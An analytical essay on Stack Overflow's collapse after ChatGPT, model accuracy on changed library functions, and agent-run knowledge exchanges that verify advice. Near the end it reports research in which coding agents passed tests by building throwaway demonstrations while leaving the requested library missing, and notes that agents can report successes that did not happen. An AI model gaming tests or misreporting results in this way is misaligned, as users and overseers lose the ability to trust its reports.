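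A model can check Lundblad's code in this way. Given 999,999 bytes, the code calculates a logarithm to base 1,000, gets slightly less than 2 and rounds down to 1, which selects kilobytes. It then divides by 1,000 to get 999.999 and rounds to one decimal place, which gives "1000.0 kB". Everything needed to find the error is in the code, so a model that works through this case can reject the answer despite its thousand upvotes. But the model has to think of trying a value just below the next unit, and the people who wrote the other answers apparently didn't.

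Reasoning about the numbers can't show that RFC 1534 was wrong to give a field number as 51 instead of 53, because the designers could have assigned either one. A correct and an incorrect value pass the check equally often, so the chance that the value is correct stays at 50%. Remembering that 51 belongs to another field would help, but the model would have had to learn that arbitrary fact from a reliable text too.

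Kalai and colleagues similarly distinguish errors that reasoning can fix from those it can't. DeepSeek-V3 miscounted the letter D in "DEEPSEEK", while DeepSeek-R1, which reasons step by step, spelled the word out and counted correctly. Reasoning can't recover a stranger's birthday this way.

Many programming questions fall between these cases. The choice of seconds or milliseconds for a function's time limit is arbitrary, but a model with access to the library can run the function and measure which it uses. A model can't test whether a legal rule requires keeping records for one year or two in this way. It needs the current text and some way to know that it is the corrected version, such as the label in Gracia's experiment.

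People who judge only by content also sometimes disagree with the community. In *Gender Disparities in StackOverflow's Community-Based Question Answering*, evaluators read questions and answers without seeing votes or names, and their choice of best answer matched Stack Overflow's 66% of the time. Where the choices differed, users may have followed reputation or earlier votes, but askers may also have learned something from running the code that the text didn't show.

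More reasoning doesn't supply that missing information. When Lacombe and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Flash a larger budget for thinking about the IPCC statements, it became more overconfident, and beyond a modest budget its accuracy stopped improving or fell. The amount of evidence behind an IPCC statement depended on the studies the report's authors had reviewed, and a single sentence rarely contains enough information to infer it.

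## The decline of Stack Overflow

Some facts about software get into training data only because a programmer ran some code and posted what happened. Programmers now post such results far less often on Stack Overflow. The number of new questions per month had already dropped from about 207,000 in March 2014 to 109,120 in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, according to Cornelißen. By September 2026 it was 969, or about 32 a day.

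### How reliable the monthly counts are

The figures come from the Stack Exchange Data Explorer, a public tool for querying the network's database. The query counts the questions created each month that are still on the site. Published results are nearly the same for older months but differ more for recent ones. The table compares the figures that PPC Land, a marketing news site, published in August 2026 with those that Cornelißen published at the end of October.

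| Month | August reading | October reading |
|---|---|---|
| March 2014 | 207,204 | 207,169 |
| December 2024 | 17,938 | 17,915 |
| December 2025 | 3,314 | 4,166 |
| June 2026 | 1,076 | 1,705 |
| July 2026 | 1,442 | 1,175 |
| August 2026 | – | 1,019 |
| September 2026 | – | 969 |

Deletions explain some of the differences. Users and moderators keep deleting questions long after they are posted, so a later reading should be a little lower. July 2026 fits this pattern, and a mid-August reading of 1,304 in Huxiu's *Stack Overflow快死了，新提问竟比内测时还少* (2026) falls between the other two. But deletions can't explain why the count for June 2026 rose by 58% between the readings, and the count for December 2025 by 26%. Moderators can restore deleted questions, which would raise a count, but neither article mentions hundreds of restorations, and one of the readings may be wrong.

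The August reading looks less reliable than the October one. PPC Land noted that Wikipedia put the fall from December 2024 to December 2025 at 78%, while its own figures gave 81.5%. Cornelißen's figures give 77%. From June to July 2026, questions rose by 34% in the August reading but fell by 31% in the October one, so there is no good evidence of a recovery that summer.

Cornelißen's data end on October 24, when the month's count was 808 questions. At that pace, October would end with about 1,040. September's count of 969 will probably shrink as deletions continue, since July's fell by a tenth between mid-August and late October. The monthly figures for 2026 could be off by hundreds of questions, but that makes little difference to a fall of more than 99%.

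Deletions also make the fall since March 2014 look somewhat smaller than it is. Users and moderators have had more than twelve years to delete that month's questions, so the original number was higher than 207,169.

### The slow decline before ChatGPT

The Pragmatic Engineer's *Stack overflow is almost dead* dates the start of the decline to around 2014. March 2014 was the busiest single month, but yearly totals stayed above two million from 2013 to 2017, so activity was closer to a plateau for several years. PPC Land gives these totals:

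| Year | New questions | Average change per year since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2,183,926 | – |
| 2018 | 1,876,061 | −7% |
| 2020 | 1,855,259 | −1% |
| 2022 | 1,336,266 | −15% |
| 2023 | 788,512 | −41% |
| 2024 | 398,648 | −49% |
| 2025 | 108,981 | −73% |

The decline was already accelerating before ChatGPT, although the comparison with 2020 may exaggerate this because activity rose in the first year of the pandemic. If the number of questions had kept falling by 15% a year after 2022, users would have asked about 820,000 in 2025, more than seven times the actual number.

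People often blame the slow decline on strict moderation. PPC Land cites research on 968 posts by new users, 49% of which met obstacles such as closure, no response or an unexplained negative score. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Are LLMs making StackOverflow irrelevant?* also points to competition from video and from programming groups on Discord and Telegram, where asking questions was more relaxed, and criticises the company for not responding to either. Stack Overflow also wants each question asked only once, so there should be fewer new questions to ask as the archive grows.

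Strict moderation probably worsened the fall in questions after 2022, since people who expected a hostile reply had more reason to switch to a chatbot, which wouldn't close their question as a duplicate. But moderation alone is a poor explanation for the fall. People had been complaining about it for years by 2022, and programmers still posted more than 1.3 million questions that year.

Poleg, in *Questions Humans Still Ask*, warns that a moderators' strike in 2023 and the site's changing rules on AI-written content also complicate the figures after 2022. *AI Didn't Start the Fire*, by the Community Data Science Collective, attributes the strike to long-standing grievances that had accumulated, not to AI alone.

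### Estimating ChatGPT's effect

To separate ChatGPT's effect from Stack Overflow's existing decline, *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024) estimates what would have happened without ChatGPT, using four similar sites where it was less available or less useful. Two were programming sites, the Russian version of Stack Overflow and China's Segmentfault, chosen because OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in Russia or China. The other two, Mathematics Stack Exchange and MathOverflow, cover university and research mathematics, which ChatGPT was poor at then.

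Their method, called difference-in-differences, compares the change on Stack Overflow with the change on the other sites over the same weeks:

log(posts on site p in week t) = αₚ + λₜ + β × Tₚₜ + error

Here αₚ is the usual level of activity on each site, and λₜ covers anything that affects all the sites in a given week, such as a holiday. T is 1 for Stack Overflow after ChatGPT's release and 0 otherwise, so β measures how far Stack Overflow departed from the pattern on the other sites.

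The researchers used data from the 48 weeks before ChatGPT's release and the 25 weeks after it. They estimated β at −0.163, which means posts (questions and answers together) fell by 1 − e^(−0.163) ≈ 15% on average. The standard error of 0.058 gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5% to 24%. The effect grew as more people took up ChatGPT and levelled off at about 25% by the end of April 2023.

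Weekly posts on Stack Overflow fell by a third, from about 60,000 to 40,000. An estimated effect of 25% implies that activity on the comparison sites fell by roughly 11% over the same period, since 0.89 × 0.75 ≈ 0.67. The estimate excludes that 11%, on the assumption that Stack Overflow would have declined by that much anyway.

The comparison is reasonable only if activity on all the sites would otherwise have moved in parallel. It did in 2022, and the result held when the researchers allowed for different long-term trends or left out the Russian and Chinese sites. They consider 25% a lower bound, because some people in Russia and China reached ChatGPT through VPNs, which would have reduced activity on the comparison sites too. AI-written answers on Stack Overflow would also hide part of the fall in human activity. The moderators' strike can't have affected the estimate, because it began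 in June 2023, after the data end.

Burtch and colleagues used another method and found a similar fall, about 20% within 15 weeks of the release, according to del Rio-Chanona and colleagues.

Neither estimate covers the much larger fall since then. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues tracked the raw count until spring 2024, when it had fallen to about 30,000 posts a week, but did not extend the comparison. By then, people in Russia and China had access to other capable models, and newer models were much better at mathematics, so no unaffected sites remained for comparison.

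AI tools are still the most likely main cause of the later fall. Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026) reports that the share of surveyed developers using them rose from 44% in 2023 to 62% in 2024 and 79% in 2025. Video, chat groups and strict moderation had been around for years, and none is known to have changed nearly as much in that period. But this argument rests on timing, so it can't show how much AI contributed to the 99% fall since November 2022.

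### Which questions disappeared first

The number of easy questions fell fastest. Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, studied questions posted from two years before ChatGPT's release to three years after. They sampled 30 questions about Python for each day, 54,600 in all, and had a language model grade them as basic, intermediate or advanced. They checked the model's grades against 124 questions that four trained people had all graded the same way.

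The share of basic questions in the sample fell from an average of 33.5% before the release to about 6.7% three years after it. The share of advanced questions rose from 15% to 53.8%.

But these are shares of a total that was shrinking quickly. Programmers also asked far fewer advanced questions, though the decline was slower than for basic ones. If the mix for Python held for the whole site, advanced questions would have fallen from about 16,000 in November 2022 to 2,200 in December 2025, and basic ones from about 37,000 to fewer than 300.

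Han and colleagues also measured the code in the questions by its cyclomatic complexity, which increases with each branch or loop. After three years, it was about 4.9% above its earlier trend across 13 programming languages, a small change compared with the shift in the grades. Either the questions became harder in ways that don't add branches to the code, or the model's grades exaggerate the shift.

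The researchers also expected that people would first stop asking about the topics on which models had the most training text, which they estimated roughly from the number of earlier Stack Overflow questions. Across 30 languages and nearly 2.3 million questions, the number of new questions ended up about 80% below its earlier trend, and it generally fell more for languages with more earlier questions. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues had found the same tendency in the first six months, using the number of GitHub projects in each language as their measure.

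Han and colleagues conclude that the decline in easy questions occurred almost entirely in topics with plenty of data, but their estimates are less clear-cut. The table shows how much the trend in each share changed after ChatGPT's release, in percentage points per week.

| Questions | Most common fifth of tags | Rarest fifth of tags |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | −0.13 | −0.11 (not significant) |
| Intermediate | −0.14 | −0.09 (not significant) |
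| Advanced | +0.26 | +0.24 |

The estimates for common and rare tags are close. The rarest fifth of tags account for only about 0.2% of all tag use, so there are few questions to measure, and a real decline could easily fail to reach statistical significance. Most of the lost easy questions were certainly about common topics, mainly because most questions of any kind were about common topics.

Other researchers have also found that routine questions declined first. According to Knowledge at Wharton, Neha Sharma of the Wharton School found that many of these questions appear to have moved to AI tools, while more novel problems still needed human experts.

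ChatGPT may not be the only reason for the change in questions, because Stack Overflow banned AI-written posts within a week of ChatGPT's release. *The Double-edged Effect of Banning Generative AI on Online Question-and-Answer Communities* (2026) found that users with more experience asked a growing share of the questions on Stack Exchange sites after such bans. A ban may attract people who want an answer from a human, and those people may ask harder questions. On Stack Overflow, the release and the ban came too close together to separate their effects by date.

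Losing basic questions does little harm when the archive already has a good answer. It does more harm when the right answer changes, as it did when Python 3.8 removed time.clock(). To correct the archive, someone had to try the old answer, get an error and ask about it or leave a comment. A programmer who gets the same error today can ask a chatbot to fix it, and nobody else sees the correction.

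### Who stopped contributing

Studies disagree about whether beginners or experts cut back more on posting. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues grouped posts by how many the user had written before and repeated their comparison for each group.

| Author's earlier posts | Estimated change in posts |
|---|---|
| None | −8% |
| 1 to 10 | −22% |
| 11 to 100 | −22% |
| More than 100 | −15% |

Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found that posts by first-time authors fell least. They could not explain why Burtch and colleagues had instead found a sharp drop in posts by new users. They also found that answers fell more than questions among people with more than ten earlier posts, and suggest that answering had become less rewarding because fewer developers would see the answer.

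Kenny Ching of the University of Auckland tracked 24,304 contributors over 17 months to study those who left altogether, according to InfrastructureNews' *Non-expert contributions look increasingly similar* (2026). Less established users tended to leave first. After generative AI became widely available, high-reputation users left at an increasing rate and gradually closed the gap, while the rate for less established users did not speed up in the same way.

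This could reconcile some of the findings. If experts leave at a lower rate than beginners but only the experts' rate is rising, a study that compares rates over a few months would find more attrition among beginners, while one that follows the trend for longer would find the increase among experts.

Ching's explanation is "signal compression". If a chatbot can produce an answer that looks expert, a real expert's answer no longer stands out, so experts have less reason to write one. But a record of who left and when can't show why. Experts may also have left because fewer people were reading, or because there were fewer easy questions that earned points quickly.

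The acceptance data also fit the explanation poorly. Kim and colleagues looked at habitual answerers, people who had written at least ten posts in the year before ChatGPT, 80% or more of them answers. After ChatGPT's release, their acceptance rate rose by about 2.3 percentage points, while the rate for habitual askers who wrote answers fell by 2.0 points. Experts' answers therefore still stood out to askers, though the experts may have felt unappreciated anyway.

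About 20,000 of the 926,739 users in the study, or 2.2%, were habitual answerers. Their weekly output, which had been about 3.8 answers per person a year earlier, dropped immediately by about 0.2 and kept falling. A site that depends on so few people for much of its expertise can lose a lot of that expertise when a few thousand leave.

The average number of answers per person rose among habitual askers, mostly because those who stopped answering had written relatively few answers each. This made the group appear to offset some of the decline. Of the habitual askers who had written answers before ChatGPT's release, 4,506 stopped and 2,802 continued. Another 611 habitual askers answered for the first time, so the number who answered fell by more than half, from 7,308 to 3,413. Those who continued wrote about as many answers as before.

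### Votes, answers and acceptance

For training data, it matters whether each new answer still gets as many votes, rival answers and corrections as it used to, and a count of questions doesn't measure this checking.

Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found no initial effect of ChatGPT on the number of upvotes and downvotes a post received in its first five weeks. They used the five-week limit to give old and new posts equal time to collect votes. Kim and colleagues used answer acceptance instead of votes because the scores in the data dump are running totals.

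If the number of posts fell by 25% and votes per post stayed the same, users also cast about 25% fewer votes on new posts.

Answers seem to have fallen more than questions. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues estimated that questions fell by an average of 10%, and questions and answers together by 15%. With about 1.4 answers per question, as in Kim's data, that implies answers fell by nearly a fifth. The margins of error are wide enough that the true declines could be equal. But if the gap is real, more questions had one answer or none, and readers had fewer alternatives to compare.

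None of these studies covers votes or unanswered questions in 2026, when new questions dropped to around a thousand a month. A calculation shows why the number of voters matters. Suppose, as in the earlier illustration, that 3% of readers upvote a correct answer and 2% upvote a wrong one. One of each is posted on the same day, and the same number of people read each answer.

| Readers of each answer | Correct answer ahead | Tied | Wrong answer ahead |
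|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 78% | 6% | 16% |
| 40 | 45% | 30% | 25% |

The score puts the correct answer ahead about three-quarters of the time with 400 readers, but less than half the time with 40, even though each reader judges as well as before. Ranking answers in a corpus by score would then rely on a much weaker signal, and a cut-off of three or four votes would remove most of the correct answers along with the wrong ones.

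It is unknown whether a typical answer has lost that many readers. As PPC Land points out, the number of new questions doesn't measure traffic. It also leaves out votes, comments and edits on old posts, so if people still correct old answers, the monthly figures don't count that vetting.

Stack Overflow has much less new material to check. At 1.4 answers each, the 969 questions from September 2026 would receive about 1,400 answers, compared with about 150,000 for November 2022.

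Some of the new answers are probably AI-written despite the ban. *Where Language-Model Vocabulary Rose on Stack Exchange* (2026) found that wording typical of language models rose more on sites with a lot of code. Part of the rise came from 9,573 regular authors who answered both before and after ChatGPT's release, so new accounts pasting in chatbot replies can't explain all of it. Vocabulary is weak evidence about any single answer, because people also pick up phrases from the text they read. Still, Han and colleagues treated posts made after the ban as a stand-in for human writing, and some of those posts may have been AI-written.

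### Reddit and Wikipedia

Reddit has not had a comparable decline. Han and colleagues attribute this to its social character, since a chatbot can replace a technical answer more easily than a conversation with other people. But according to research that Kim and colleagues cite, newcomers posted more in communities about factual topics after ChatGPT's release, while experts posted less in some communities with many loyal users. These changes could weaken fact-checking even if total activity holds steady.

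Research cited by Kim and colleagues found that Wikipedia page views and edits fell more for articles whose content ChatGPT could largely reproduce. The overall change is much smaller than Stack Overflow's. PPC Land reports that human traffic to Wikipedia fell by 8% in a year, while total visits rose because of automated crawlers.

A likely reason for the difference is that Stack Overflow grows mainly when someone is stuck and asks for help. When people get that help privately, they don't post a question for experts to answer. Wikipedia's editors can correct an article without waiting for a reader's question, although fewer readers may eventually mean fewer new editors.

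### The 2026 survey and the company's reply

*The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (Stack Overflow, 2026) reports that 64% of developers in the site's annual survey said they visited it less for simple questions. But 16% said they visited more to check the sources of AI answers, a smaller share than in 2025. When they look for answers, 83% search online and 70% ask an AI.

The survey probably understates how many people have left. Stack Overflow recruits many participants through its own site, so developers who no longer visit are less likely to see the invitation. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues raised this problem about the 2023 survey, which had 89,184 responses. The 2025 survey had more than 49,000, and the latest figure is 30,903 (Stack Overflow, 2026). The people who still respond may be unusually attached to the site, in which case 16% overestimates the share of all developers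 who visit more.

On October 29, 2026, the company published a reply titled "The reports of Stack Overflow's death are greatly exaggerated". Its head of community argued that such predictions "confuse a change in how people access knowledge with the disappearance of the knowledge", as quoted in Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026). On this view, a developer who gets an answer inside a code editor may still be relying on what another developer posted on Stack Overflow. The company also pointed to its business beyond the public site, including a new exchange for AI agents. Chief executive Prashanth Chandrasekar had earlier told ITPro that "Stack is far from dead" (*If it would go away tomorrow, I wouldn't even notice it*).

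Neither the passages on Slashdot nor the company's argument contradicts the question counts. The archive of roughly 24 million questions and 36 million answers is still online, and AI developers can keep training on it while hardly anyone adds to it. The argument is much weaker for software released in 2026, because old answers can't include what happens when someone runs the new version.

The company also says that developers report asking more advanced questions. That fits the rising share of advanced questions in Han's sample, but the total number of questions has fallen so far that the site almost certainly receives fewer advanced ones than it did in 2022.

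Developers who visit Stack Overflow to check an AI answer could help keep the archive accurate. A developer who follows a chatbot's source to an old thread may notice that the code no longer works. Future readers and training corpora benefit only if that developer then votes on the answer, comments on it or edits it, and the survey results don't show how often this happens.

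## Where new checked knowledge could come from

In August 2026, when a chart of Stack Overflow's decline was spreading on X, the developer Pieter Levels asked what the next models would train on if people stopped writing new material online, Huxiu reported. Neha Sharma of the Wharton School told Knowledge at Wharton that AI systems were "thinning the source that created them". As an argument, the worry runs like this:

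1. Models learned much of what they know about software tools from public questions and answers.
2. People now post little about new tools.
3. No other source carries comparable vetting.
4. Future models will therefore be less reliable about new tools.

The argument also assumes that models answer from memory, but a coding agent (a model that can read files and run commands) can often inspect the new tool directly.

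### Public questions about new tools

Models learned from Stack Overflow, but nobody knows how much. Stack Exchange made up only 2% of LLaMA's training text, and models also learn from manuals and finished code. Forum threads include error messages, failed attempts and the eventual fix, which manuals and finished code seldom contain. Training the same model with and without forum pages would measure how much the forums contribute, but no such result seems to be public.

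There is better evidence that people post little about new tools, at least on Stack Overflow, where the whole site received 969 new questions in September 2026. Sharma and Simin Li of Tulane University analysed about 9.3 million questions from 2018 to 2023 and called a question novel if its topic tags had never appeared together before. After ChatGPT's release, novel questions at first rose by 3.9%, or about 1,672 a month, while questions on existing topics fell by 13.4%. That monthly increase alone was larger than the site's total for September 2026. A new combination of tags can involve only old tools, so the novel questions were not necessarily about new ones.

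Some of this knowledge now appears elsewhere, such as in GitHub discussions. In *Stack Overflow Built a Platform for AI Agents. Its Community Wants It Gone*, goncalovelosa describes watching the coding agent Claude Code struggle for fifteen minutes with an outdated way of connecting to a database. A public GitHub discussion had resolved the problem three weeks earlier, but the agent didn't find it in time.

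### How models handle changed libraries

If the conclusion is right, models should do worse on software that changed recently. *LibEvoBench* (Cipollone, Titov and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on three popular Python libraries, PyTorch, NumPy and SciPy. It compared functions that stayed the same across all the versions it covered with functions that developers had added, removed or altered. The models had to complete real code, name a function from its description and recall a function's parameters, all without tools.

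| Model | Unchanged functions | Changed functions | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 92.0 | 86.4 | 5.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 92.3 | 86.1 | 6.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3 | 82.4 | 6.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 87.8 | 78.5 | 9.3 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 80.2 | 68.9 | 11.3 |

The gap was widest for the most recent library versions. Larger Qwen models scored higher overall, but their accuracy fell just as steeply from older versions to newer ones. Letting three of the models reason for longer raised their scores, but the decline was no less steep.

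Telling a model which version the program used did not help. Cipollone and colleagues attribute this to training text that mixes code from many versions, which makes it hard for the model to link a version number to the matching code. Adding a description of the function raised accuracy by 10 to 20 points, though part of that gain probably came from clarifying which function the programmer wanted.

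These results show that models are weaker on functions that changed, but they don't show that models are getting worse. Successive GPT models made fewer errors while Stack Overflow was shrinking. Older models had struggled with similar tasks. *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies* (2026) reports that GPT-4o solved only 39.9% of 116 version-specific Python problems within ten tries, though the tests differ, so the scores aren't directly comparable. A new library with few users would also be a harder case than PyTorch, NumPy and SciPy, which are among the most widely used libraries in Python.

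### Reading the library instead of remembering it

An agent can make up for missing knowledge of a library by reading the library's files. In *Can Agents Design Libraries for Agents?* (2026), GPT-5.6 Luna read 2 library files at low effort and passed 51.4% of tasks, while at high effort it read 15 and passed 84.5%. Higher effort also gives the model more time to think, so reading may explain only part of the gain.

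With a minimal prompt, however, agents never opened the library in 24% of trials. Cipollone and colleagues point out that a model looks something up only when it notices a gap in its knowledge. If a function has changed but the familiar call still runs, nothing prompts the model to check.

Having the right text in the prompt doesn't guarantee a right answer. In *When LLMs Lag Behind*, Ashik, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models information about 270 changes to Python libraries made after the models' training. With only a short description of each change, the models adopted it about 75% of the time, and about 43% of the code examples that adopted it ran. With full documentation, about 66% ran. Prompting the models to reason or check their drafts added another 11 points. Most of these models were small and all are now old, so newer ones would probably do better. Still, the results suggest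 that documentation can replace much of what a model would otherwise need to remember.

### What other sources check

Some alternatives to forum votes check technical knowledge more directly. They differ in who can see the result.

| Source | What it checks | Who can see the result |
|---|---|---|
| Official documentation | The maintainers' account of how the tool should work | Everyone, for public tools |
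| Tests | Whether particular inputs give the expected results | Everyone, for public projects |
| Computer-checked proofs | Whether a formal statement follows from its assumptions | Everyone, if the authors publish them |
| Private chat logs | Whether a user was satisfied or the code ran | The AI company |
| Paid experts | A specialist's judgment | Usually the company that pays |
| Licensed forum data | Other users' votes, comments and corrections, if the licence includes them | The licensee, and visitors to the public pages |

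Official documentation is the best source for arbitrary choices, such as units. But it describes what the maintainers intended, and they can leave things out. Cipollone and colleagues found that PyTorch's `torch.Size` was missing from the official documentation until July 2024, although it had been available since the library's earliest releases.

Agents could help by reporting such gaps. *Let's Help Agents Share Their Work* proposes that agents test documentation and report any bugs, omissions or better methods they find. Agents don't seem to do such checks without being told to. *From Agent Behaviour to Agent-Friendly Documentation* (2026) examined 557 sessions and 33,097 pull requests from agents and found no explicit sequence in which an agent used documentation to validate its work. Instruction files for agents and the agents' own working notes made up 60.5% of their interactions with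 documentation.

AI companies' private logs may be the largest source of newly checked answers. When a programmer pastes an error message into a chatbot, tries its suggestion and reports back, the company gets the problem, the failed attempts and the fix. A coding agent's logs can also include test results, which are often better evidence than an upvote. But a user's thanks, like an accepted answer on Stack Overflow, may show only that the fix worked once on one computer. Privacy rules may limit what a company can train on, and outsiders can't read or correct the logs.

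If their private logs are as useful as they appear, large AI companies already have a way to vet answers that could replace forum votes. The loss of those votes would then mainly hurt open models, academic researchers and people looking for answers without a chatbot. Huxiu expects some knowledge to move from public pages into AI companies' private logs.

Paid experts can answer questions about tools that have no public archive yet, and can explain why an answer is wrong. But someone has to choose their questions, whereas forum users asked about whatever had just broken, including problems no company would have thought to ask about. Experts are also expensive, so they are more likely to cover important or common tools than obscure ones.

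### Whether data licences include votes

Stack Overflow sells AI developers access to its data. A banner above its *Dispatches from O'Reilly* (2026) advertises the data as "decades of verified, technical knowledge", and the company's October post, which Slashdot reproduced, describes "human-validated content" that AI developers use to train models. It is unclear from these descriptions whether buyers receive votes, accepted-answer marks or edit histories. Reddit also licenses its data, but it is not publicly established whether those deals include votes.

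Even if a licence includes votes, developers might use them only to sort or filter answers, as several did with the free database dumps. A licence also can't supply checks that nobody has made.

### How Stack Overflow for Agents works

Stack Overflow launched a test version of Stack Overflow for Agents in June 2026. The company wanted to stop agents from solving the same problem repeatedly and losing the solution when each session ends. Agents post questions, reusable designs called Blueprints, and "Today I Learned" notes about problems they have worked through.

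Suppose version 3 of a library changes the unit of a time limit from seconds to milliseconds. An agent whose program stops too early searches the site and finds nothing. It tests the function, discovers the change and drafts a note for its owner to review. Once the note is published, another person's agent finds it, multiplies its own time limit by 1,000 and reports whether this worked.

InfoQ's *AI Coding Agents Get a Stack Overflow of Their Own* describes the owner's review as a requirement. The launch announcement describes it as an instruction in the skill file, the agents' guide to using the site, so the review may depend on the agent following it. Each agent is linked to its owner's Stack Overflow account, which gives the owner a reason to read the draft carefully.

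The site separates two judgments that ordinary votes combine. According to the skill file in skills.sh's *sofa* (2026), an agent votes when it has read a post and formed an opinion, and verifies when it has applied the advice and seen what happened. A verification can report that the advice worked as written, worked with changes or did not work. On the original Stack Overflow, an upvote on Lundblad's code could mean that someone had run it or liked how short it was.

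goncalovelosa explains that votes and verifications feed into a trust score, with verifications counting for more. A negative score indicates evidence of risk, and a score of 60 or more counts as trusted. Agents can also see the votes and verifications behind the score. The skill file contains a warning that they should treat trust as "a prioritization signal, not a guarantee".

According to Stack Overflow's announcement, agents earn reputation from verification, not from creating posts. Under an earlier version of the skill file, reproduced by pow-tac in *Stackoverflow for Agents Sofa*, an author can also gain reputation when other users' agents vote for a post or confirm that it helped. An agent can't build reputation from its own activity, and false or misleading contributions can reduce it.

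These records could be better training data than ordinary votes, because they connect a piece of advice to an outcome and the conditions in which someone tried it. Developers would have to keep that information with the advice, or it would be lost, as forum scores often were. Agents file the reports themselves, and goncalovelosa notes that they can mistakenly report a success that didn't happen, so a saved test result would be stronger evidence than a statement that the fix worked.

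### Reception and use

Stack Overflow's existing users disliked the new service. When goncalovelosa wrote about the launch, the announcement on the site's discussion forum had a score of −48, and all twelve answers were critical. In the most popular answer, a user asked how the company would make money from agents that don't look at advertisements. In another, a user pointed out that Stack Overflow's terms of service banned AI agents.

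Users also objected that the new posts did not have a Creative Commons licence, unlike the original questions and answers. The company promotes the posts to AI labs as a record of real failures and their solutions, but a training corpus limited to openly licensed text, such as the Common Pile, could not include them without a suitable licence.

Little public information is available about how much Stack Overflow for Agents is used. In October, EconoTimes' *Stack Overflow for Agents Saw Creation Rise Up to 10 Times* (2026) reported that people were creating agents on the service at up to ten times the earlier rate, partly because of a ChatGPT plugin, but gave no absolute numbers. In November, skills.sh listed 497 installations of the skill file, but this is not a count of users because agents can also read the file directly on Stack Overflow's site.

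Agents use "Today I Learned" posts and Blueprints more than questions and answers, according to the notes for PHP Architect's December 2026 podcast *My AI Agent Posts to Stack Overflow Now, with Alex Lato*. This makes sense if agents usually solve a problem before posting about it. Stack Overflow does not appear to have published the number of verifications or how often they report failure. Those figures would be much better evidence of whether the service is producing checked knowledge than the number of agents is.

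### Mozilla.ai's cq

Mozilla.ai introduced a similar open-source project, cq, in March 2026. An agent queries cq before starting unfamiliar work and proposes a new entry when it learns something useful. Mozilla.ai's example is a payment service that returns a success code even when the message contains an error. Other agents can confirm an entry or mark it as out of date. When it announced cq, Mozilla.ai had a working prototype but only "ideas" for confidence scores and reputation.

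A later release, described in *cq exchange*, added private online storage and a public collection that any agent can search. People review their own agents' proposals and accept or reject them in a browser. At that point, only Mozilla.ai's staff could add entries to the public collection, and the company was designing a way to accept entries from others. The project had gained more than 1,100 GitHub stars, which indicate interest but don't measure how many agents had confirmed anything.

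Stack Overflow's service therefore had a more developed system for strangers to check each other's advice, while cq kept tighter control over what became public. That control may be worthwhile. O'Reilly's *agent skills work* reports that curated skill files raised agents' success rate by an average of 16.2% across 84 tasks, while files written by models gave no consistent benefit. The tasks didn't test either exchange, but the result gives reason to doubt that publishing more agent-written notes will help without careful selection.

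### When agents share the same mistakes

Agreement among agents is weaker evidence when their errors are related. Two agents that run the same model may misunderstand the same instruction or overlook the same unusual input. Stack Overflow's rule against counting an agent's own activity prevents some self-promotion, but agents belonging to different people may still run the same model.

A standard formula shows how much this can matter. Suppose n agents each estimate how well a fix works, with equally large errors, and ρ is the correlation between any two agents' errors. Their average is as precise as the average of this many independent estimates:

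effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

| Number of agents | No correlation | Correlation of 0.2 | Correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 3.6 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 100 | 4.8 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 5.0 | 2.0 |

If agents' errors have a correlation of 0.2, a thousand agents provide no more information than five independent ones, and adding more hardly changes this. The figure is illustrative, since nobody seems to have measured the correlation on either exchange. People's errors are correlated too, but separate people should usually add more information than copies of one model because their training and experience differ more.

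Using models from different companies helps only if those models make different mistakes. *Can Agents Design Libraries for Agents?* found that OpenAI's Astra and Anthropic's Fable produced very similar designs for command-line libraries. Both may have chosen a good design, but the result also shows that two companies' models can agree without being very independent. In Gracia's test of EU law, models from three companies gave the same wrong answer about a packaging test.

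Some developers already rely on agreement between agents. One participant in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) gives two agents the same prompt and trusts a report more when their answers are similar. If Stack Overflow recorded the model behind each verification, readers could at least tell whether fifty reports came from one model or several.

### What running the code can establish

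Agents that share a model can still gather evidence from outside it by running code. If an update removes a function, calling that function produces an error no matter how many models recommend it. This is the best reply to the concern that the agents' checks aren't independent, and it also weakens the claim that nothing can replace forum vetting.

Running code can also create new checked examples. *Generative Compilation* (2026) started with the 100 most downloaded packages for the programming language Rust that had released a new version in the previous six months. An AI agent found the packages whose functions had changed and wrote programs that used those functions, and the researchers selected 30 programs by hand. Tests checked whether other models could fill in missing parts of these programs. An AI company could use the same approach to make training examples about a new library before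 anyone has asked a question about it.

Repeated runs are most useful when something differs between them, because running the same code again on the same system will usually give the same result. Running it on another operating system, with another library version or with unusual input can reveal something new, even if both agents use the same model.

The model still has to choose what to run, and ordinary use can miss a rare error for a very long time. Lundblad's original code failed for sizes within 0.005% of the next unit. If file sizes are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, that affects a fraction of

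ln(1 / 0.99995) / ln(1000) ≈ 0.0000072

or about one file in 140,000. A thousand agents each formatting one randomly chosen file would have a 0.7% chance of finding the bug. One agent that thought to test 999,999 bytes would find it immediately. Different models might help here by suggesting different inputs.

A computer-checked proof can cover every input instead of a sample. A proof could show that Lundblad's code never displays "1000.0 kB" when it should display "1.0 MB", but someone has to state that requirement first. The article in Stack Overflow's *Dispatches from O'Reilly* makes the same point about tests, which check a condition reliably once someone has decided what counts as correct.

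An agent can also pass a test without doing what its user asked. In *Building to the Test* (2026), researchers asked agents to build software libraries. Agents that could use the tests while working put the tested behaviour into a throwaway demonstration and left the library unused or missing. A report that every test passed would have been accurate, but someone who installed the library would not have got what they wanted.

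Code that runs today may still be a poor choice if it uses functions that developers are phasing out. In *Environment-Aware Code Generation* (2026), a baseline model passed 30.49% of a set of tasks when the test allowed outdated functions, but only 21.95% when it required current ones. More than a quarter of the passing answers therefore relied on outdated functions. Running the code might produce a warning, but only if the library's developers had added one, and the agent would still have to pay attention to it.

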